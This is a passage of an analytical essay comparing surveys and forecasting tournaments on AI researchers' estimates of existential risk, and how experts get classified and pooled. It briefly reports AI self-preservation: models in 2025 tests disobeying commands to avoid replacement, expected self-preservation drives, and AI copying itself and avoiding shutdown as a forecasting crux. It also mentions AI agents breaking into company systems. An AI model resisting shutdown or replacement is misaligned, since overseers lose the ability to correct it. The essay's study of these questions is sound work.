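| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not be aligned with human interests |
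| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing control as AI systems become more capable |
| All five, if no answer is in two categories | 12.0% | |

The five shares add up to 12.0%, so at most 12.0% of answers fall into any of these categories. The real figure is lower if some answers have more than one of these codes, and could be as low as 4.0% if every answer in the group has three. Some overlap is likely, because the shares in UCL's full list add up to about 137%, an average of about 1.4 codes per answer.

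Even 12.0% would not measure the share who fear extinction. The person worried about high-stakes decisions might have had loans or medical treatment in mind, and the one who finds AGI "most interesting" doesn't clearly express any worry. But someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus may have been coded under malicious use, and that person might well expect the virus to kill everyone. The headline figure of 3% is best read as the share who raised existential risk in fairly explicit terms. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

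People's expectations of the technology also affect their worries. About half of UCL's respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of this group worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% versus 2%). Sorting researchers by these expectations instead of their chief worry would group them differently again.

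### Probability and chief worry

The two results can be true of the same people because estimating the probability of a disaster is different from naming a biggest worry. A researcher might give AI a 10% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at some point, and be almost certain that AI-generated lies will damage the next election. If a survey asks for their biggest worry instead of a probability, they may well name misinformation, because it is happening now and they know what it looks like.

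If UCL had asked the AI Impacts respondents its question and got the same answers as in its own survey, 58% would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about 3% would have named existential risk as their chief worry. At least 55% would then have given that outcome a 5% chance or more without naming existential risk as their chief worry. A majority can therefore count as worried under the threshold rule even if almost nobody ranks extinction first.

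AI Impacts found much the same order of concerns when it asked a question closer to UCL's. It gave 1,345 respondents a list of 11 harmful scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. This similarity is good evidence that the gap between the surveys comes largely from their questions.

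Asking respondents to name only one worry also makes every worry look rare. Malicious use was the most common category in the UCL survey, at 10.6% of answers, but this does not mean that nine in ten AI researchers are unconcerned about criminals using AI. Only 1.3% named damage to the environment. Karanam makes this mistake in the title by using the 3% figure to answer whether researchers are concerned about existential risk. The survey shows that few of them consider it their main concern.

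The 5% figure has the opposite weakness, because a respondent can answer 5% without thinking the risk deserves priority. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, defined as research mainly aimed at reducing any of AI's risks. Respondents also read a description of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

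### What neither survey measured

Neither survey reports separately how many researchers worry about extinction. AI Impacts combined extinction with disempowerment because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity's story. It admits that this leaves unclear how much probability respondents gave to everyone dying, and it sees some evidence that the portion is low, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. UCL's category is also broader than extinction, covering fear of any "catastrophic or irreversible harm" from advanced AI.

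People who quote the survey often leave out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says the median view among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the 10% is for either extinction or disempowerment. The headlines of January 2024 also left out disempowerment when they reported the 5% figure.

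The surveys also provide little evidence about the views of people inside AI companies. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among AI Impacts' respondents as among its non-respondents, and UCL grouped all firms together, so neither survey can test Coxon's account of what people at the leading companies believe in private. AI Impacts found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. This doesn't necessarily contradict Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned, because he was describing AI companies and AI Impacts' sample was largely academic.

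Other samples leave out other people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts did not recruit from the main AI ethics conferences, where she would expect to find specialists in present-day harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, almost all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Such experts know the subject, but may have chosen it because they were already worried. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company, so the survey is no substitute for a survey of insiders either.

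The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of sample. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language researchers in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey left each person to decide what "plausible" meant, so someone who gives such a catastrophe a 5% probability could answer either way. For that reason, the language researchers may not be less concerned than the people AI Impacts surveyed, even though the result seems lower.

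### The newest surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, during the argument over Coxon's resignation. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% responded, down from 15%, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* contrasts this broader sample with video interviews of 12 current and former AI company employees, whose organisers admit that the group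 is not representative.

The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely anything in between, so the median jumps from one to the other once half of the sample gives at least 10%. Across the three versions in 2023 combined, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the share rose by only about four points. A median can also hide a bigger change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. The share above a stated threshold is more useful than the median for classifying experts because it shows how many people moved.

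The new results again show a gap between probability and concern. In the 2024 answers, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but fewer than half said the same of either scenario involving a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio concludes that UCL's 3% does not refute the AI Impacts figures, and adds that researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The results appeared in 2026, but the answers are nearly two years old.

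The news site Cybernews surveyed only 103 researchers, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40% of them gave at least a 10% probability to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That share is within the range AI Impacts found in 2023, but "catastrophe" may include much milder outcomes than extinction or permanent disempowerment. As the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% misaligned AI systems.

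Cybernews put both questions to the same people, so its survey allows a more direct comparison of the probability they gave catastrophe with their chief worry. If more than 40% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and only 20.4% chose misalignment, then at least about a fifth of respondents gave catastrophe that chance but chose a different worry. Some of them may have expected misuse to cause the catastrophe, for example through biological weapons, which Cybernews listed under misuse. The two questions also covered different periods. Even so, the answers fit the explanation that people can take a disaster seriously and still rank other risks higher.

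The sample is too small and too loosely defined to show how common these views are. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed, and that 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. It does not say how many people Cybernews invited. Even in a random sample of 103 people, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points. Coxon's resignation the previous month may also have made worried researchers more willing to take part, or made respondents more worried.

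Journalists nevertheless wrote opposite headlines about these 103 people. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, stressed that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (39.2% favoured slowing down and 15.7% a temporary halt). Alliancy reported that researchers mainly fear how people will use AI. Both descriptions are accurate. Playtech adds that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

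## Classifying experts by their reasons instead of their numbers

Some researchers have sorted experts by their beliefs about AI, or by the arguments they accept, instead of by the probability they give, because two people can give the same probability and agree on little else. For example, of two people who put the probability of extinction at 1%, one may think superintelligence is centuries away, while the other expects it soon but trusts people to keep control of it. A technical breakthrough next year ought to alarm the first person but might not trouble the second.

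### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements based on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Some answers tended to go together, and Field describes two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" outlook believe that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook believe that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

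These clusters are groups of statements, and the respondents don't divide as neatly. Field doesn't say how many respondents held either outlook. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Both views are reasonable for someone who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing others say 20%. Growiec and Prettner treat the clusters as two populations of experts, one with a low p(doom) and one with a high one, but the survey doesn't support this because it reports no p(doom) estimates.

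The sample is also too small to show how common each outlook is. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, about 10%. Very few were safety researchers, probably seven, since that group's average scores on all nine statements are whole numbers divided by seven (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7 and 4.29 is 30 ÷ 7). Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so they can't represent the whole profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and people in industry averaged 3.57. The two groups were much closer on whether self-preservation drives will emerge (3.71 and 3.36), although that belief is central to the "agent" outlook.

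### Whether sceptics have missed the arguments

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and gain resources. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, 63% had at most heard of it, and the remaining 16% presumably knew a little about it. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it.

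The link between knowing such concepts and being concerned is weak. People who knew of instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23), but familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Of those who knew the concept, 29% believed that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Since at most about 23 people knew it, the difference comes to two or three people. The safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very concerned, could account for much of the link.

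Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14% must have agreed while being unfamiliar with the term.

Even a strong link would not show whether knowledge led to concern or the reverse. Field tested this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little to rule out chance. 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

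In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people estimated the risk before and after attending an event at Harvard University, and their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This is some evidence that hearing about the subject can raise concern, at least for a few hours. But the participants were volunteers who already thought the risk was high, and 64 of the 89 had no connection to a university, so the result is weak evidence of how a sceptical machine-learning researcher would react.

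### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a much longer test in April and May 2023. In an earlier tournament, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert had put it at 3%. Critics suggested that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments. In the new test, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks trying to understand each other.

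The organisers chose the sceptics from people who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, the organisers chose people they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics read background material on the risk, questioned specialists and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the concerned group. Members of the two groups also held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

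The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of that fall was unrelated to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

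This is evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the case for concern. It is not decisive, because the organisers picked people who were still sceptical after months of a tournament designed to encourage persuasion, and such people may be unusually hard to convince. A researcher who has never thought about the subject might respond differently to 80 hours of reading.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Small changes are partly unavoidable when an estimate starts low. A person's current probability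 should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone whose estimate is 0.1% would be inconsistent if they saw more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1% (10% × 1% = 0.1%).

The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, so asking the same 22 people again would be informative.

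Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. A threshold for the probability of extinction by 2100 therefore separates the two groups partly by how fast they expect the world to change.

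They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements arose because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

The label "sceptic" fits some of the sceptics badly. Several described themselves as concerned about AI, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. If a sceptic is someone who thinks the risk doesn't deserve priority, it is hard to apply the word to people who want action against a risk they put at 1%. The two groups' final estimates also nearly met, as the highest among the sceptics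 was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

The question's definition of existential catastrophe also affected the grouping. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over billions of living people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive, but this change did not bring their view much closer to the sceptics'.

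### Kinds of sceptic

Yampolskiy sorts objections to AI risk into six classes. Critics who raise objections about priorities accept that the danger may be real but think it is too distant or that something else matters more. Technical objections include the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that people can always turn an AI off. Objections about safety work include the claim that nobody can do useful research on the problem yet. Ethical objections include "Let the Smarter Beings Win". One of the remaining classes contains objections that Yampolskiy attributes to bias, and the other contains a few miscellaneous ones, such as the hope that regulation will prevent any problems.

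A threshold would badly misplace some of these positions. Someone who thinks smarter beings should win might expect AI to replace humanity, and so have a very high p(doom), without being worried at all. Yampolskiy also defines an "AI safety skeptic" as someone who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe, and such a person could easily put p(doom) at 99%.

An expert's reasons are most useful for showing what evidence should change their mind. The table does this for five people who doubt that AI will cause extinction or who reject the estimates.

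| Person | Reason for doubt | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Machines won't try to preserve themselves unless someone programs them to | Models that resist replacement without being programmed to |
| Steven Pinker | Intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit | One system that outperforms people at nearly everything |
| Gary Marcus | Nobody has explained convincingly how an AI could kill everyone | A plausible route that survives expert criticism |
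| Zack Korman | Smaller disasters will give people chances to respond | Serious accidents that change nothing |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Nobody can test the estimates | A way to test them |

Anthropic's tests in 2025, in which models disobeyed commands to avoid being replaced, bear directly on LeCun's reason but hardly at all on Marcus's. A list of p(doom) figures would not show that difference. But people often have several reasons, and the one they mention in an interview may not be their main one. For example, if Marcus heard of a plausible way to kill everyone, he might still doubt that an AI would want to use it.

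Assigning people to classes also takes judgement. Khlaaf's complaint about method doesn't clearly match any of Yampolskiy's listed objections, but it does fit a category in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' positions into chains of reasoning. In that category, two speakers argued that doom scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms, or on machines having intentions they cannot have, so giving these scenarios a probability is invalid. Five speakers argued that other threats, such as nuclear weapons or climate change, were more credible, and two that the danger was too distant to act on now. All three arguments support giving AI extinction risk less attention, but the early arrival of advanced AI would most directly undermine the last one.

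Yampolskiy separates scepticism from denial. A denier rejects any concern about AI, even about systems already in use, while a sceptic doubts the danger from future superintelligence. He considers scepticism more reasonable because nobody can yet test a superintelligent system. The distinction is useful because it separates Marcus, who has urged the US Senate to regulate AI more strictly, from someone who thinks AI can do no harm.

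Yampolskiy blurs the distinction elsewhere by defining denial as unwarranted doubt about the "scientific consensus on AI risk", including its effects on humanity. He adds that people can be implicit deniers if they accept the science but don't act on it. Under that rule, an engineer who puts extinction at 10% and keeps building more powerful models might count as a denier. The word also invites a comparison with climate change, which Yampolskiy makes himself, but climate scientists can point to long temperature records. Calling someone a "denier" also implies that there is a consensus to deny, but surveys have found opinions on extinction from AI divided.

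### High risk and high benefit

Labels such as "doomer" and "sceptic" place everyone on a single scale from worried to unworried. Luye Bao and colleagues instead measured the risks and the benefits that AI scientists expect separately. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) appears to describe the same survey that the team published in a journal in 2025. In March and April 2022, the team invited 29,655 authors of AI papers at US institutions, and 2,352 (8%) completed enough of the questions to be counted.

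Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various effects, such as improving people's health or threatening personal liberties. The analysis then grouped people with similar patterns of answers. The table shows the shares from the dissertation and those that O'Donovan and colleagues quote from the 2025 article.

| Profile | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article |
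|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, high benefit ("ambivalent") | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Low risk, high benefit ("supportive" or "positive") | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| High risk, low benefit ("sceptical") | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Middling on both ("ambiguous") | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Low on both ("indifferent") | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists rated both high risks and high benefits as likely, so they weren't simply undecided, and a two-sided label doesn't fit them. In the dissertation, scientists' views of how beneficial AI would be barely helped predict how risky they thought it was, once Bao allowed for factors such as age, politics and field. This is good evidence that risk and benefit need separate scales.

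The sizes of the other groups are less certain. Between the two analyses, the sceptical group shrank from 21% to 9.5%, the ambiguous group tripled, and only the ambivalent share stayed the same. This suggests that the boundaries between groups depend on the statistical method.

Bao's "sceptics" are sceptical of AI and expect it to do harm, whereas a sceptic in arguments about extinction usually doubts the harm. A reader could easily mistake the 9.5% of AI scientists who were "sceptical" for the share who dismiss the danger.

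None of the survey's questions was about extinction. The four risks the dissertation used to form its groups were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and lost jobs. The ambivalent scientists might therefore put the probability of extinction at 20% or at zero. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the share of scientists in each group may have changed. A new survey could apply the same method to extinction by asking experts how likely it is and what benefits they expect from AI. It might find a large group with views like those of Dario Amodei, who warns of catastrophe and runs a company that hopes to transform medicine.

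### Accelerationists and normal technology

An accelerationist wants AI development to go faster, which is a view about policy and doesn't require any particular estimate of the risk. Someone could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still want faster development, perhaps because they expect AI to cure diseases or fear that a rival country will build it first. Even so, "accelerationist" usually appears as the opposite of "doomer", and Field gives both as examples of name-calling.

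In practice the two are related. Field asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. Those who chose "soon" leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who chose "never" disagreed (1.8). But people can be optimistic about AI without being accelerationists. In Bao's survey, even the supportive group leaned towards disagreeing that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from unknown risks (2.7 out of 5).

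*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three outlooks on technology. MIRI presents AI mainly as a threat to human survival. Techno-optimists, whose outlook is close to accelerationism, believe that more technology can solve any material problem, and see stagnation and excessive regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible, but doesn't fear AI as an existential threat. Its p(doom) would be near the techno-optimists', though it might well side with MIRI on whether to build a particular system.

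One person can also hold parts of more than one outlook. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts experts by what they predict. Its categories include an "extinction doctrine" and a "dominance doctrine" that includes predictions about competition between superpowers. Some supporters of the extinction doctrine accept parts of the dominance doctrine, arguing that a race would lead developers to neglect safety and so make losing control more likely. Others who predict a race argue for going faster because of it.

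Positions on policy change quickly too. Growiec and Prettner noted that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had given fairly high p(doom) estimates, about 10–25%, but were developing AI without slowing down. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, and Musk has agreed with him.

The title of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay, "AI as normal technology", has become a label for people who reject predictions of both doom and imminent superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues apply the label to AI researchers in general. They argue that because researchers worry mainly about misuse, misinformation and jobs, they tend to see AI as normal technology rather than potential superintelligence.

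That inference is doubtful, because about half of the same researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey left AGI undefined, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking of a fairly ordinary technology. But those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Both views were more common in the same group, which would be odd if "accelerationist" and "doomer" were simply opposites.

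## How labels and definitions of expertise change the weight given to an opinion

People classify experts partly to decide whose opinion should count for more. Researchers who study forecasting do this openly when they choose whom to ask and which formula to use to combine the answers. In ordinary argument, people often do it implicitly by using a label such as "doomer", which can lead a listener to discount an opinion before hearing the reasons for it.

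### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It had 89 superforecasters, whose forecasting records were mostly in politics and economics. The other 80 participants were experts, whom the organisers chose from hundreds of applicants by looking at publications and work history. Of these, 32 counted as experts on AI, and the rest specialised in nuclear weapons, biology, the climate or long-run risks in general. (A summary that Hadshar wrote with the Institute swaps the sizes of the two groups, but its own tables include 88 superforecasters.)

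It is unclear how much some of the AI experts knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers.

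Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could win money for persuasive arguments. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
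| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This is some evidence of bias among the worried participants, but the superforecasters changed their views just as little.

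### Pooling the two groups

Anyone who wants a single estimate from the tournament has to decide how much weight to give each group. The table shows the results of applying five weighting rules to the same two medians for extinction by 2100.

| Rule | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| AI experts only | 3% |
| Equal average of the two medians | 1.69% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.07% |
| Average weighted by the number of people | 1.03% |
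| Superforecasters only | 0.38% |

The first rule uses the simplest narrow definition of expertise, while the last does the opposite and favors a forecasting record over knowledge of the subject. The equal average is (3% + 0.38%) ÷ 2. Weighting by the number of people brings the result closer to the superforecasters' estimate because 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered.

To calculate the geometric mean of the odds, each probability p is first converted to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 3% becomes 0.0309 and 0.38% becomes 0.00381. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which converts back to a probability of 1.07%. Some forecasters prefer this method because it treats a tenfold difference in odds the same way at any level. It also gives consistent answers whether people estimate the chance of extinction or the chance of survival.

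A confident sceptic affects the geometric mean much more than the equal average. If the superforecasters had said 0.00038%, a thousand times less, the equal average would have fallen only from 1.69% to 1.50%, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.07% to about 0.03%. How small a small estimate is barely changes an ordinary average, while it strongly affects a geometric mean, even though few people can reliably distinguish between such small probabilities. If one person answers 0%, the geometric mean is 0% regardless of the other answers.

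The method used to pool individual estimates can make an even larger difference. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chances of possible precursors to an existential catastrophe. Six members gave figures for AI of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The mean is 17.3%, the median is 13%, and the group's published figure is 9.7%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds. All three are defensible summaries, but only the mean and the median reach a 10% threshold.

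### Whose record is better

A pooling rule could instead give more weight to people who forecast well. This is difficult for extinction because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. The tournament used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Among the fifth of AI experts who did this best, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Among the best fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%.

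However, that top fifth included only five experts, and guessing other people's opinions isn't the same as being right about the future. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that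 occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts.

A rule based on those four questions would favour the experts, whereas reciprocal scoring favours people with low estimates. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects like the climate and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought the long-term disasters were. The record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%, though underestimating AI progress is a worrying mistake for someone whose low estimate depends on slow progress.

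### The expert panel in 2026

The Institute now runs a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in a paper of the same name (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The forecasts of its 339 selected experts mostly fell far short of warnings by the heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

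Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimates under two assumptions about progress by 2030, a slow scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without either assumption, and insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the superforecasters'.

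| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave to a similar catastrophe in 2022, even though AI has advanced faster than most of them expected. The superforecasters' median has barely changed. The experts' estimate was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice as high in 2026. The panel is made up of different people, so the lower median suggests that a headline about what "AI experts" believe can depend heavily on which experts the organisers recruit. It doesn't show that experts have become calmer.

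These estimates cover a much broader range of outcomes than extinction. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If the same ratio applied to the panel, its experts would put extinction at a little over 1%, but we can't tell from the panel's question whether it does. The Institute compares the panel's figures with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure was not a probability of extinction, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between him and the panel.

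Experts' estimates of the risk depend heavily on how much progress they expect, and are five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the panel's slow scenario already assumed more progress than some forecasters expected, for example in household robots. Those forecasters had no scenario that matched their view.

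The last row of the table shows a difficulty with choosing forecasters by their record. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's own test, so a strict rule based on record might have to count AI models as experts. The models' median for 2100 is more than twice that of the human experts. This higher figure should not be treated as independent support for the worried side, because the models learned from human writing that includes many arguments about AI risk.

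In October 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished their criticism of extinction estimates as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They would not base policy on any pooled figure. Pooling can cancel out individual errors, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Narayanan nevertheless advises the Institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable, because the objection is to estimates of existential risk, not to forecasting in general.

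### Agreement among people who chose the field

People who enter a field because of what they already believe, as many AI safety researchers did, are more likely to share mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their judgements independently.

Suppose someone who studies the question with an open mind has a 60% chance of ending up worried if the danger is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Learning that one such person is worried then doubles the odds that the danger is real. Ten people who reached that view independently would multiply the odds by 2^10, or about 1,000. But if only worried people take jobs in safety research, ten safety researchers will all be worried whether or not the danger is real, and their agreement doesn't change the odds. It would be more useful to know how many people studied the arguments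 and then went to work on something else.

The same thing can happen in reverse among people who build AI. If 40 of 100 engineers are worried and half of the worried ones leave, only 20 of the remaining 80 are worried, so the share falls from 40% to 25% without anyone changing their mind. Anyone who then surveyed the engineers would find them fairly unconcerned. At companies such as Anthropic, which also attract worried people, the share could rise or fall.

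Selection also affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested this, but participants who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to rate the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases higher, which suggests that something besides knowledge of AI affected their answers.

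Even without selection, people who read the same work and talk to one another make similar mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of n people is ρ, their average is about as informative as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

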